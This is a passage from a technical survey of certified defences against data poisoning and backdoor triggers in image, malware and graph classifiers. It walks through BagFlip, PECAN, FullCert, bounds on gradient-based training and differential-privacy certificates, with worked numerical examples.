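- The noisy value equals the clean value. This has probability q under clean data and lowers t by 1.
- The noisy value equals the attacker's value. This has probability γ and raises t by 1.
- The noisy value is some third value, which leaves t as it was. Black-and-white pixels have no third value.

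If the sample contains c poisoned examples, the sample and the test input together have (c + 1)s changed features, and t lies between -(c + 1)s and (c + 1)s. The total number of features d does not affect these probabilities. It matters only indirectly, because the models still have to learn from data with noise in every feature.

The defender doesn't know which features the attacker changed, but the noise affects all features and values in the same way, so the bound depends only on how many features were changed. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) proved this for changes to a single input, and showed that it is enough to compare a vector of zeros with a vector in which some of the zeros have become ones. Zhang and colleagues use this result to show that the worst attack makes all the changes it is allowed, s in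 each of r training examples and s in the test input. One calculation for given r and s therefore covers all attacks of that size.

### One pixel and two training images

As a small example, suppose the training set has two images, and these and the test image each have a single black-or-white pixel. Each model trains on one training image drawn at random, and q = 0.8. The attacker changes the pixel in one training image and the pixel in the test image, so n = 2, k = 1, r = 1 and s = 1.

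Half the time, the model trains on the unchanged training image. In that case, only the test pixel helps distinguish the clean data from the attacked data. Under clean data, the pixel keeps its value with probability 0.8, which gives t = -1, and flips with probability 0.2, which gives t = 1.

In the other half, the model draws the poisoned image and two pixels are changed. Both keep their clean values with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which gives t = -2. Exactly one flips with probability 0.32, and both flip with probability 0.04. Halving these probabilities gives the clean probabilities in the table.

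| Poisoned images drawn (c) | t | Probability, clean data | Ratio | Probability, attacked data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -2 | 0.32 | 16 | 0.02 |
| 0 | -1 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 1/4 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 1/16 | 0.32 |

Suppose the models give the right label with probability 0.95 on clean data. The worst classifier makes its errors at the bottom of the table, where an attack multiplies them the most. It gets everything in the last row wrong, which accounts for 0.02 of its 0.05 error and becomes 0.32 under attack. The other 0.03 is in the row above, where errors become four times as common, so it becomes 0.12. The total error under attack is at most 0.44, so the right label still has a probability of at least 0.56 and the prediction is safe.

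If the attacker poisons both training images, every model trains on a poisoned image. The outcome with two flipped pixels then has a probability of 0.04 on clean data and 0.64 under attack. An error of 0.05 could include this entire outcome, so the right label could lose its majority. The certified radius is therefore one poisoned image.

The same steps give the threshold that the right label's probability must exceed for each r. It is 87.5% if the attacker only adds the trigger to the test image, 93.5% with one poisoned training image and 96.9% with two.

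The earlier table with outcomes o1 to o4 shows this same case without a trigger. If the attacker leaves the test image alone and the defender adds no noise to it, the only randomness is which training image the model draws and whether its pixel flips. Outcomes o1 and o2 are the two versions of the unchanged training image, and o3 and o4 are the two versions of the poisoned one. The worst case was 0.8, again starting from 0.95. Changing one pixel in the test image lowers the worst case to 0.56.

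### Adding one example at a time

With real data, a sample can contain anywhere from 0 to k poisoned examples. Each draw hits a poisoned example with probability r/n, so the number of poisoned draws follows a binomial distribution. The clean probability of the group with c poisoned draws and distance difference t is

(k choose c) × (r/n)^c × (1 - r/n)^(k - c) × T(c, t),

where T(c, t) is the probability of t under clean data, given c poisoned draws.

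T is easy to find when c = 0, because only the test input has changed features. Each further poisoned example adds its own contribution to t, independently of the others. To get a total of t from c poisoned examples, the latest one may contribute u if all the rest, including the test input, contribute t - u. Adding up over every possible u gives

T(c, t) = Σ T(c - 1, t - u) × T(0, u).

T(0, u) appears here because a poisoned training example has s changed features, just like the test input. With one pixel, T(0, -1) = 0.8 and T(0, 1) = 0.2, so T(1, 0) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, as before. If labels can change, the training examples have one more feature than the test input, and Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different distribution for each example they add.

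A group's probability under attack is its clean probability divided by its ratio. The paper multiplies by the ratio in one remark, but this must be a slip, since it defines the ratio as clean probability over attacked probability. Multiplying would give the first row in the table for the two images a probability of 5.12.

The defender can now rank the groups by t and find the worst case as in the example with two images.

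Without the recurrence, a program would have to go through every combination of distances for all the examples in a sample. Zhang and colleagues say this would take on the order of k × d^(2k) steps. For MNIST, with d = 784 and k = 100, that number has about 580 digits. The recurrence reduces it to the order of d³ + k²d² steps, or about 6.6 billion. The program then has on the order of k²d groups to rank, or about 8 million.

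Most of those groups have zero probability. Since t can't go beyond (c + 1)s in either direction, a one-pixel trigger leaves at most 10,403 groups with nonzero probability. A program that used this limit could probably run much faster than estimated here.

Some of the probabilities are extremely small. If 0.5% of the training examples are poisoned, the chance that all 100 draws are poisoned is about 1 in 10^230. Some intermediate values were too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so Zhang and colleagues calculated with exact ratios of very large integers.

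### Ignoring samples with many poisoned examples

The amount of computation still grows with the square of k, and k can be in the hundreds or thousands. But if the attacker has poisoned only a small part of the training set, hardly any samples contain more than a few poisoned examples. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave out all groups with more poisoned draws than a chosen cutoff.

To keep the certificate valid, the defender assumes the worst case for the groups left out, in which the models are always right on clean data and always wrong under attack. The defender therefore subtracts the clean probability of these groups from the probability of the right label, and counts nothing for them under attack.

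Zhang and colleagues explain why this works by comparing the calculation to packing a knapsack. Each group is an item that can be cut into pieces. Its volume is its probability under clean data, and its value is its probability under attack. Finding the worst classifier means filling a knapsack of volume p1, the probability of the right label, with the lowest possible total value. Leaving out a group amounts to setting that item's value to zero. This can only lower the total, so the result is never higher than the true worst case.

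It is also lower by at most the total probability of the free items. This is the chance that a model draws more poisoned examples than the cutoff allows, because the positions it draws don't depend on what the examples contain.

In BagFlip's example, each sample has k = 150 training examples and 0.5% of the training set is poisoned, so a sample contains 0.75 poisoned examples on average. Ignoring samples with more than six poisoned examples loosens the bound by at most 1.23 in 100,000. Computation time grows with the square of the maximum number of poisoned examples considered, so lowering that maximum from 150 to 6 makes the calculation about 625 times faster.

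The loss is small because these samples are rare even under attack. A bad choice of groups can weaken the bound much more. In the earlier table with four outcomes, leaving out o4 lowers the bound from 0.8 to 0.55, because o4 has a probability of 0.4 under attack. Zhang and colleagues set the allowed loss to 1 in 10,000 in their experiments. For k = 100 and 1% poisoned data, a cutoff of six also stays within this limit.

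### From a vote count to a radius

As in bagging, the defender uses the Clopper-Pearson method to turn the votes of the N models into a lower bound on the leading label's probability and an upper bound on the runner-up's. The upper bound never needs to exceed 1 minus the lower bound, since the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

The appendix by Zhang and colleagues contains another slip that matters to anyone implementing this from the paper. It gives the quantile for the runner-up as (1 - α) / (number of classes), where α is the allowed error rate. For ten classes, that is roughly the 10% quantile, which is far too low for an upper limit. Jia and colleagues use the correct level, 1 - (α / number of classes).

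With more than two classes, the leading label can win with less than half the votes, as long as it stays ahead of the runner-up. The defender calculates the lowest probability that the leading label could have under attack and the highest that the runner-up could have. The prediction is safe if the first is above the second. To find the runner-up's highest probability, the defender starts from the opposite end of the ranking and assumes that the worst classifier predicts the runner-up on the outcomes that the attack makes most common.

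This test passes or fails for a single value of r. A larger r gives the attacker more options, so if the test fails at one value, it fails at every larger one. The defender can therefore find the radius by binary search, which takes about 16 tests for the 60,000 training images of MNIST. The test can fail even at r = 0, where the attacker poisons no training data and only adds a trigger to the test input, and in that case the input gets no joint certificate.

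Bagging and RAB have simple formulas for the radius, but BagFlip doesn't. For two classes and attacks that leave the test input alone, Zhang and colleagues derive a looser bound that a calculator can handle. With p1 as the probability of the leading label, the prediction is safe if

r < n × ln(1/(4p1(1 - p1))) / (2ks × (q - γ) × ln(q/γ)).

In this bound, the radius grows in proportion to n, and doubling either k or s halves it. For MNIST with k = 100, s = 1, q = 0.8 and p1 = 0.95, the bound gives a radius of 598 poisoned images. The exact calculation for an attack of that size still gives the right label about two-thirds of the probability, so the true radius is larger.

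The formula comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Adding a term for the trigger is possible, but the result is weak. At p1 = 0.95, changing one pixel in the test image slightly exceeds the allowance, even with no poisoned training data. The exact calculation needs only 87.5% for that case.

Once the defender has fixed the settings, the exact radius depends only on the two vote counts, so Zhang and colleagues calculate it in advance for every possible pair and store the results in a table. For N = 1,000 there are about 250,000 pairs. At test time, the defender runs the test input through all the models, with new noise for each, counts the votes and looks up the radius.

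On MNIST, training 1,000 models took about 16 hours on one GPU, or roughly a minute per model. The other methods that Zhang and colleagues tested took about as long, since drawing samples and flipping pixels adds little to training time. The methods differ more in how long the table takes to prepare. BagFlip's took 85 hours on a single processor core with the exact method and two hours with the cutoff. Bagging's took 16 seconds, and RAB uses a formula and needs no table.

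The feature-flipping method of Wang and colleagues would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory to store its table for the full MNIST dataset. The calculation grows with the size of the training set because the method adds noise to every example. BagFlip's calculation grows with k, so a larger training set doesn't make the table much harder to compute.

The Bonferroni correction covers only a planned number of predictions. After that, the defender has to train new models, which takes another 16 hours. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation of all certificates based on random sampling, and suggest looking for a deterministic method that covers backdoors and can reuse its models indefinitely.

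## Deterministic certificates from partition votes and from bounds on training

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023), a deterministic method published a year after BagFlip by the same researchers, splits the training data into fixed parts instead of sampling it. It trains a model on each part and checks separately for each model whether a trigger could change its answer. A defender can reuse these models for any number of predictions. Other methods use a single model and calculate how far poisoned data could have shifted its parameters during training. None of these methods adds random noise to the training data, and their certificates have no chance of error from sampling.

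### Counting the models that withstand the trigger

The trigger reaches every model in a partition vote, so PECAN adds an existing test-time certifier. This program takes a trained model and an input and tries to prove that no allowed change to the input alters the model's prediction.

PECAN works in three steps:

1. Split the training set and train m models, as in partition voting.
2. Run all m models on the test input, and run the certifier on each model for every trigger up to the allowed size.
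3. Predict the label with the most votes. To find the radius, count every model that the certifier could not confirm as a vote against that label.

Let a be the number of models that the certifier confirms for the leading label, b the number it confirms for the runner-up, and u the number it cannot confirm, whatever their vote. An attacker who adds or deletes r training examples changes at most r partitions. In the worst case, all r affected models had been confirmed for the leading label and now vote for the runner-up, and the trigger turns all u unconfirmed models the same way. The leading label keeps a - r votes and the runner-up has b + u + r, so the prediction is safe if

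r < (a - b - u)/2.

Suppose there are 50 models, and the certifier confirms 38 of them for "malicious" and none of the other 12. After 12 planted files, "malicious" still wins by 26 votes to 24 in the worst case. After 13, the vote is tied at 25. If ties count as failures, the certificate covers 12 planted files, or six altered ones, because each altered file counts double. If 25 or more models were unconfirmed, there would be no certificate even for clean training data.

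The same count would have shown that the earlier attack on 100 models, in which the signature changed 35 votes and six planted files changed the others it needed, was outside the joint guarantee. If the certifier had confirmed every model except those 35, then a = 55, b = 10 and u = 35, which gives a joint radius of four, compared with the training-only radius of 39.

The paper's definition of the runner-up needs a small correction when there are more than two labels. Zhang and colleagues choose the label with the second-most votes, whether or not the certifier confirmed them. Suppose the certifier confirms 31 of 50 models for "cat" and nine for "fox", while the other ten vote "dog" without confirmation. With "dog" as the runner-up, the formula allows ten poisoned examples. But those ten examples could switch ten votes from "cat" to "fox", and the ten unconfirmed votes could also switch to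 "fox", which would leave "cat" with 21 votes and "fox" with 29. An implementation should set b to the highest number of confirmed votes for any other label, which lowers the radius here to five.

PECAN allows the attacker to change a poisoned training example in any way, including giving it a wrong label or a trigger of any size. This is possible because the proof assumes nothing about the predictions of a model whose partition contains a poisoned example. BagFlip allows a narrower range of changes. A defender using PECAN can also choose the kind of trigger to guard against, such as a few changed features, a faint pattern or a patch, provided that a test-time certifier exists for it.

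Most practical certifiers sometimes fail to prove that a stable answer is stable. In PECAN, each such failure adds one to u and may lower the radius, but never makes the certificate wrong.

### One changed feature, and two real attacks

Zhang and colleagues compared PECAN with BagFlip on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training files and 2,351 features per file. The trigger could change one feature. They certified the networks with CROWN-IBP, which calculates bounds on a network's outputs, and also trained with it because that makes networks easier to certify. The networks for the two image datasets had four fully connected layers.

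On CIFAR-10 and EMBER, PECAN had much higher certified accuracy than BagFlip for every share of altered training data, with about the same normal accuracy. BagFlip changed 20% of the features on MNIST but only 5% on CIFAR-10 and EMBER, because more noise would have hurt normal accuracy. Changing only 5% of the features adds too little noise for useful bounds.

On MNIST, the comparison depends on the number of partitions. With 3,000 partitions, PECAN matched BagFlip's normal accuracy and had higher certified accuracy at every poisoning level compared. With 600 and 1,200 partitions, its certified accuracy was higher only until 0.23% and 0.42% of the training images were altered, respectively. Those percentages are close to the most that such ensembles can certify. If all 600 models agree and the certifier confirms every one, the radius is still only about 300 additions and deletions, which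 equals 150 altered images, or 0.25% of the training set. The limit is 0.5% for 1,200 models and 1.25% for 3,000, but with 3,000 each model has only 20 images to train on.

The limits are much lower for the harder datasets. Zhang and colleagues used at most 100 partitions for CIFAR-10, so PECAN could certify against no more than 25 altered images out of 50,000. They used 400 partitions for EMBER, which could certify against about 100 altered files, or 200 added ones, out of 600,000. They list these small radii among PECAN's limitations.

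They also ran the malware attack of Severi and colleagues on EMBER, with a three-feature signature in 0.1% of the training files. They used 3,000 partitions to cover 600 altered files. PECAN gave an answer only if its certificate covered the full attack, which by the formula above requires the certifier to confirm the same label for about 2,700 of the 3,000 models.

| Defense | Triggered malware passed as benign | Triggered malware detected | Triggered malware, no answer | Clean test files, correct answer |
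|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 32.8% | – | 98.4% |
| Isolation Forest, a filter for unusual training files | 28.7% | 71.3% | – | 94.2% |
| Partition voting alone | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% |
| CROWN-IBP alone | 6.6% | 28.9% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% |

Partition voting and the test-time certifier let through less malware together than either did alone. The combination still let through 2.2%, but if the certificates are right, the attack didn't cause those misses. The certificates guarantee the answer that a clean ensemble would give to the same malware without the signature, so the clean ensemble must have missed those files too.

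PECAN gave no answer for more than two-thirds of the triggered malware and 56% of the clean test files. An operator who blocked every file without an answer would stop nearly all the malware, but also many legitimate programs. When Zhang and colleagues made PECAN answer every time, 25.5% of the triggered malware passed, only slightly less than with the Isolation Forest filter, and accuracy on clean files was lower. A method that divides the features among the models, from *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023), let through only 0.7% in the same test.

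The other attack was BadNets, which puts visible patches on images. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the training images, using 8 by 8 patches on two classes of CIFAR-10 and 4 by 4 patches on MNIST. They replaced CROWN-IBP with PatchGuard++, a defense designed for patches. On CIFAR-10, 95.5% of triggered images got a wrong answer without a defense, compared with 6.2% with partition voting and 0.9% with PECAN. PECAN answered correctly on about 23% of the triggered images and abstained on nearly all the rest.

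On MNIST, the share fell from 84.9% to 0.5%, and PECAN classified 81% of the triggered images correctly. However, partition voting alone gave exactly the same results, because the threshold that Zhang and colleagues chose for the patch check made PECAN equivalent to partition voting. The MNIST test is therefore good evidence for splitting the data, but not for the joint certificate. They chose the threshold that gave the largest gap between accuracy and attack success, which a defender who hasn't seen the attack could not do.

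PECAN computes a radius in seconds once the certifier has finished. Unlike BagFlip, it needs no lookup table. With larger networks, the certifier becomes the bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues report that a more precise certifier took 42 minutes to check one small photograph against 100 ResNets, a common type of image network.

### From an interval of data to an interval of weights

Certificates based on vote counts assume that the attacker controls the vote of every model trained on a poisoned example. This is too pessimistic if the attacker can only change the example slightly, because the model's parameters can't have changed much. Bounding how much they changed requires tracking the possible changes through training.

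Take a model with a single weight w, which outputs wx for an input x. It trains on one example with input 1 and target 1, and the attacker may move that input anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. Training starts at w = 0, and each step replaces w with

w - 0.5 × (wx - 1) × x.

The number 0.5 is the learning rate, and the rest of the product is the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction. After one step, w is 0.5x, so it lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

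For the next step, interval arithmetic finds the smallest and largest result of each operation in turn. With w between 0.45 and 0.55, wx lies between 0.405 and 0.605, the gradient between about -0.65 and -0.36, and the new w between 0.63 and 0.88. Repeating this gives an interval that always contains the true range of weights, but soon becomes much wider:

| Step | Calculated interval for w | True range of w |
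|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.63 to 0.88 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.64 to 1.12 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.52 to 1.35 | 0.89 to 0.97 |

The same method then bounds the final model's output. Suppose the model answers "yes" when its output is above 0.5, and the attacker can also move a test input of 1 anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. After three steps, the output is at least 0.64 × 0.9, or about 0.58, so the answer is "yes" for every allowed combination of training and test inputs, which makes this a joint certificate. After four steps, the calculated minimum is 0.47 and the certificate fails, even though the true minimum is about 0.80.

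The interval grows because interval arithmetic ignores the connection between quantities that come from the same data. To get 0.88 in the second step, the training input would have to be 1.1 in some places in the calculation and 0.9 in others. Each update also subtracts one interval from another, which adds their widths:

new width = old width + learning rate × width of the gradient.

The interval's width can therefore never shrink, although in ordinary training each correction tends to pull different starting weights closer together. Once the interval contains the best weight, which is 1 for the clean example, the gradient can be positive or negative, so both ends of the interval move outward, as they do in the fourth step.

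### Following every step of training

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) applied this calculation to neural network training. The attacker may change every feature of every training example and of the test input by up to a small amount ε, but may not change the labels. FullCert certifies a test input if every model that could result gives the correct label to every allowed version of that input.

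The FullCert experiments used networks with three fully connected layers on two small problems. The first was Two-Moons, which has 1,000 two-dimensional training points in two interlocking half circles. FullCert certified 75% of the test points with ε = 0.001. The second was distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST, with about 9,800 training images. FullCert certified 60% of the test images with ε = 0.0001, not far above the score from always giving the same answer.

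If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one step between neighboring gray levels in an ordinary image file, so saving the image would erase it. FullCert allows this change in every pixel at once, but even a barely visible trigger is far too large for it to cover on MNIST.

Lorenz and colleagues found the same causes of failure as in the one-weight example, and showed that the bounds start to diverge once the interval of weights contains the optimum. Training for fewer steps helps. When they pretrained the model on 100 examples the attacker could not alter, certified accuracy rose with the accuracy of the pretrained model. A small learning rate should also help in theory, but on Two-Moons a rate of 1.0 did slightly better than 0.01, probably because training finished in fewer steps.

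On Two-Moons with ε = 0.01, certified accuracy rose from 71.5% with ten nodes per layer to 79% with 30, then fell to 63% with 40. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the fall to the bounds becoming less precise as the network grows.

The method needs only one model, and training on MNIST with bounds took about five times as long as training without them. The proof holds for exact real-number arithmetic, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic and doesn't account for rounding errors. Lorenz and colleagues expect these errors to be negligible in practice.

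FullCert assumes the attacker may alter the entire training set, which widens the intervals considerably. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) limits the number of poisoned examples. Networks usually learn in batches, with one update per batch, and this certificate allows up to r poisoned examples in each batch. It also covers an attacker who poisons r examples in the whole training set, since no batch can contain more than that.

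For each example in a batch, the calculation bounds the gradient twice, once with the example unchanged and once with the worst change the attacker could make. Both bounds allow for the effect of earlier poisoning on the weights. For each weight, the calculation then selects the r examples whose poisoning would move that weight the most. The worst r examples for one weight are usually not the worst for another, so no real attacker could cause all these changes at once. Selecting the examples separately for each weight keeps the calculation fast but makes the intervals wider.

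The method can handle changed labels. It can also handle planted examples with any content, as long as training clips the gradients, which limits how much any one example can contribute to an update. Training with the bounds usually took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

Sosnin and colleagues tested larger networks than Lorenz and colleagues, but mostly certified only the last stage of training. One experiment used retinal scans and a network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 nodes. They first trained the network without the rarest disease class, then added that class and adjusted only the dense layer, in batches of 6,000 scans. The bounds were useful up to about 600 wrong labels per batch. Beyond that, the guaranteed accuracy was lower than the network's accuracy before it saw the new class.

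For the same network, they also ran the main paper's only experiment in which the attacker changes the test input too, and the result was much weaker. Even without poisoned data, a change of 0.009 per pixel in the test scan reduced the guaranteed accuracy to below 50%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is just over two of the 255 steps between black and white. Because no data was poisoned, the bounds on training could not have caused this drop. Either the network was sensitive to changes this small, or the bounds on its outputs were too loose to rule that out.

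The largest network was PilotNet, which predicts steering angles from camera images. It has four sizes of convolutional layer and three dense layers, and Sosnin and colleagues again adjusted only the dense ones. They bounded the effect of altered steering angles in the training data, with up to 300 poisoned examples per batch in one test. They did not alter the camera images at test time, so the certificate covers only poisoned training data.

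In a comparison on MNIST where the attacker changes only labels, partition voting certified more test images than the bounds on training at every attack size, although it needed 3,000 models. The bounds on training apply to an ordinary model without changing how it learns, but they often need larger batches and fewer passes through the data than usual to give useful results.

### Skipping to the end of training

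In the example with one weight, the intervals widen because the calculation follows every step. With enough steps, training would reach w = 1/x, whatever route it took. Since x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the final weight lies between 0.91 and 1.11. A formula for the end of training gives this exact range without accumulating errors.

Ordinary neural networks have no such formula, but extremely wide ones nearly do. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) uses the known result that, with a suitable loss function, an infinitely wide network learns the same classifier as a support vector machine, which labels an input by its similarity to the training examples. The network's architecture determines the similarity measure, which describes how strongly correcting the network on one example would affect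 its output for another.

With two labels, written as +1 and -1, the output for a test input t is

Σ yᵢ αᵢ Qₜᵢ,

where yᵢ is the label of training example i, Qₜᵢ is its similarity to the test input, and αᵢ is the weight that training gives to the example. The sign of the sum is the prediction. An attacker who changes features changes the similarities, and through them the weights.

The certificate comes from an optimization problem. Gosch and colleagues first calculate an interval for every similarity, given how far the attacker can change the features. If the attacker also controls the test input, the intervals for Qₜᵢ become wider too. They then state the conditions that the weights αᵢ must satisfy at the end of training. Within these limits, a solver looks for the similarities and weights that push the output furthest toward the other label. If even those can't change the output's sign,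 the prediction is safe.

For n labeled examples, this problem has (n + 1)² + 5n variables. The solver's running time depends mainly on the 2n of these that are yes-or-no variables. A training set with 20 labels needs 541 variables, 40 of them yes-or-no. MNIST, with 60,000 labels, would need 3.6 billion variables, so the method suits problems with few labeled examples.

Gosch and colleagues therefore tested it on graphs, where a network predicts each node's label from the features of that node and the nodes linked to it. They used 20 labeled and 1,215 unlabeled nodes from Cora-ML, a graph of papers linked by citations, and 20 labeled and 4,640 unlabeled nodes from a graph of Wikipedia articles. The main experiments used networks with one hidden layer of infinite width.

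The attacker may change the features of some nodes by up to a distance δ, but not the labels or links. Two of the four settings cover only poisoning. In the other two, the attacker also changes the test node, so those certificates are joint. The defender can name trusted nodes that the attacker can't change.

In the joint tests, most graph networks had clearly higher certified accuracy than a network that ignored the links. This held even when the attacker could poison only unlabeled nodes, which the network without links never uses in training. A likely reason is that many graph networks average features over linked nodes, which dilutes a change to any one node. The two designs that sum the features instead did worst among the graph networks in every setting.

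Gosch and colleagues also ran an attack against the same models. When δ was small, the attack succeeded just beyond the range that the certificates covered, so the bounds could not be improved much. At larger δ, there was a gap between where the certificates stopped and where the attack succeeded. The intervals treat each similarity separately, but an attacker who changes one node's features changes all its similarities together.

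For networks of finite width h, the certificate holds only with high probability, and the outputs may differ from those of an infinitely wide network by on the order of ln(h)/√h. Up to an unknown constant factor, this is about 0.22 at width 1,000 and 0.014 at width one million. A certificate for the infinite network is therefore good evidence about a very wide one, but shouldn't count as a proof for a network of ordinary size.

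Later work has extended these methods mainly to other kinds of change in the training data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers poisoning bounds, differential privacy and unlearning (removing an example's influence from a trained model) in one framework. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) looks for the largest number of flipped labels that leaves a prediction unchanged, with the test input held fixed. Gosch et al. studied poisoned labels and links in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026).

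### Choosing between votes and bounds

| Method | Changes to training data | Changes to the test input | What it requires of the learner | Largest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECAN | Any change to a few examples | Any trigger that the certifier can handle | Repeatable training and a test-time certifier | 600,000 files, 3,000 small models |
| FullCert | Tiny feature changes to all examples | Tiny changes to all features | Step-by-step training of a small network | About 9,800 images, three layers |
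| Sosnin and colleagues | Limited or unlimited changes to r examples per batch | Small changes, in one experiment | Gradient-based training, with clipping for unlimited changes | Dense layers of a steering network |
| Gosch and colleagues | Small feature changes to chosen nodes | Small feature changes, in two of four settings | A network of infinite width | 4,660 nodes, 20 of them labeled |

With all four methods, the defender can certify any number of test inputs without retraining or a Bonferroni correction, but the work per input differs. PECAN runs the certifier on all m models. Bounds on training need only one pass through a single model, with intervals in place of weights. The method for wide networks solves a new optimization problem for each test node.

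*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* criticizes earlier joint certificates, including FullCert, for covering only simple training procedures, particular models or narrow kinds of attack. This criticism seems fair for certificates that bound training, but less so for PECAN, which works with any learner that has a suitable certifier. The same paper also builds on partition voting, but replaces the certifier with Gaussian noise on the test input.

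PECAN is the best fit of the four for the malware detector. An attacker who submits files to a public platform can choose their content freely, and the signature may change a feature by a large amount. FullCert and the wide-network certificates cover only small changes to existing examples. Sosnin and colleagues can bound the effect of planted files with any content, but that bound does not cover the signature in the test file, and in their test with scans the guarantee quickly disappeared when the attacker could change the test input.

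## Combining training and input guarantees through privacy accounting

PECAN combines a training guarantee with a test-input guarantee by counting models. When both guarantees come from random noise, counting is not enough, and the defender has to work out how the two kinds of noise act together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, a May 2026 preprint by Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, does this with methods from differential privacy. Researchers developed these methods to track how much a model reveals about its training data over thousands of noisy training steps.

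### From privacy to robustness

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records, with some randomness in the training. The training is differentially private if adding or removing one patient's record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. If it is, someone who examines the model can't learn much about that patient. For the same reason, an attacker who plants one record can't change those probabilities much.

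The definition also works for a single test input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats an image as the database and similar images as its neighbors. The definition is useful here because it limits how far the distribution of outcomes can move, even though no one's privacy needs protecting.

The privacy profile measures that limit. For a joint certificate, an outcome consists of a trained model and a noisy copy of the test input. Write P(A) for the probability of an event A on clean data and Q(A) for its probability under attack. For a multiplier β, the profile H(β) is the largest value of

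P(A) - β × Q(A)

over all events and all allowed attacks. Papers on privacy usually write e^ε for β and δ(ε) for H(β).

Now let A be the event that the model gives the leading label, which has probability p1 on clean data. Since P(A) - β × Q(A) can't exceed H(β), the probability of the leading label under attack is at least

(p1 - H(β)) / β.

Every β gives a valid bound, so the defender can use the highest bound. With two classes, the prediction is safe if that bound is above 0.5.

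For the earlier table with outcomes o1 to o4, this gives the same worst case as the Neyman-Pearson ranking when β = 0.25. Subtracting a quarter of each outcome's attacked probability from its clean probability gives 0.375 for o3, 0.3 for o1, 0.075 for o2 and 0 for o4, which add up to H(0.25) = 0.75. With p1 = 0.95, the bound is (0.95 - 0.75)/0.25 = 0.8. A different β can give a much weaker bound. For β = 1, the profile is 0.3 and the bound is only 0.65.

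The ranking gives a curve of the worst case for each value of p1. Each β gives a straight line that touches this curve from below, and together the lines determine the curve. Saxena and colleagues call the curve the primal view and the lines the dual view, and prove that a defender can convert either into the other without loss.

With more than two classes, the defender also needs a bound on the runner-up, whose probability on clean data is p2. The certificate holds if

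max (p1 - H(β))/β + max (1 - p2 - H(β))/β > 1,

where each maximum may use a different β. The first term is a lower bound on the probability of the leading label under attack. The second is a lower bound on the probability of getting any label except the runner-up.

### Adding up the evidence from two kinds of noise

If the training noise and the input noise are independent, the joint likelihood ratio for a model and a noisy input is the product of their separate ratios. Its logarithm is therefore the sum of their log ratios, and the defender needs the distribution of that sum.

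This is easy if both parts are Gaussian, because the sum is Gaussian too, and manageable in BagFlip, where every ratio is a power of the same number. But private training can involve thousands of steps, each with its own random batch and noise, and the total has no usable formula. Adding a different kind of noise to the test input makes an exact formula even less likely.

A computer can still calculate the distribution numerically by rounding the log ratios to a grid, listing the probability of each value and combining the lists by convolution, the same calculation that gives the chance of each total when rolling two dice. Saxena and colleagues use Google's differential privacy library for this. The library gives an upper bound on the combined profile, so rounding can weaken the certificate but not make it wrong.

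### Private training with a noisy test input

DP-SGD is a private version of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network in small batches. It includes each training example in a batch independently with probability λ, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed maximum length, and then adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients. Sigma is the scale of this noise in units of the maximum gradient length.

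For a joint certificate, the defender also adds Gaussian noise to the test input. The attacker may add or remove up to r training examples and change the test input by up to a given Euclidean distance. Because DP-SGD clips the gradients, the added examples can have any content and label. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one addition.

The certificate takes four steps:

1. Split the attack into cases with exact numbers of additions and removals. For r = 10, there are 11 cases, from ten additions to ten removals.
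2. For each case, find the pair of distributions, one clean and one attacked, that is easiest to tell apart.
3. Combine the pairs for all the training steps with the pair for the test input.
4. Check the certificate inequality in every case.

In the second step, the worst case is that all these gradients have the maximum length and lie along the same line, so the defender only has to consider one number per training step. On clean data, each removed example that would have been in the batch raises this number by 1, and under attack, each added example in the batch lowers it by 1. Gaussian noise of scale sigma makes both shifts harder to detect.

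Saxena and colleagues used λ = 128/50,000, or 0.00256, in their CIFAR-10 experiments. If the attacker adds ten images, about 97.5% of the batches contain none of them and have the same distribution with or without the attack. Nearly all the others contain exactly one. With sigma = 3, a shift of 1 in a single batch is hard to detect, but the evidence accumulates over thousands of batches.

For the test input, the worst pair consists of two Gaussians whose centers are as far apart as the attacker can move the input.

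Splitting the attack into cases gives a stronger certificate because the defender can choose the best β for each case. A single profile for the whole attack would have to take the highest H(β) among all the cases, and one β would have to work for all of them. The defender doesn't need to be that pessimistic because the attacker has to commit to one mix of additions and removals.

The numerical result is hard to check by hand, but it can be approximated. With settings like these, each DP-SGD step behaves almost like Gaussian noise of scale sigma/λ, or about 1,170 here. Eight passes through CIFAR-10 take 3,125 steps, so r changed examples have about the same effect as a shift of r × √3,125 / 1,170, or 0.048r, in units of the noise scale. A change to the test input adds a shift equal to its length divided by the scale of the input noise. The square of the total shift is the sum of the squares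 of these two shifts.

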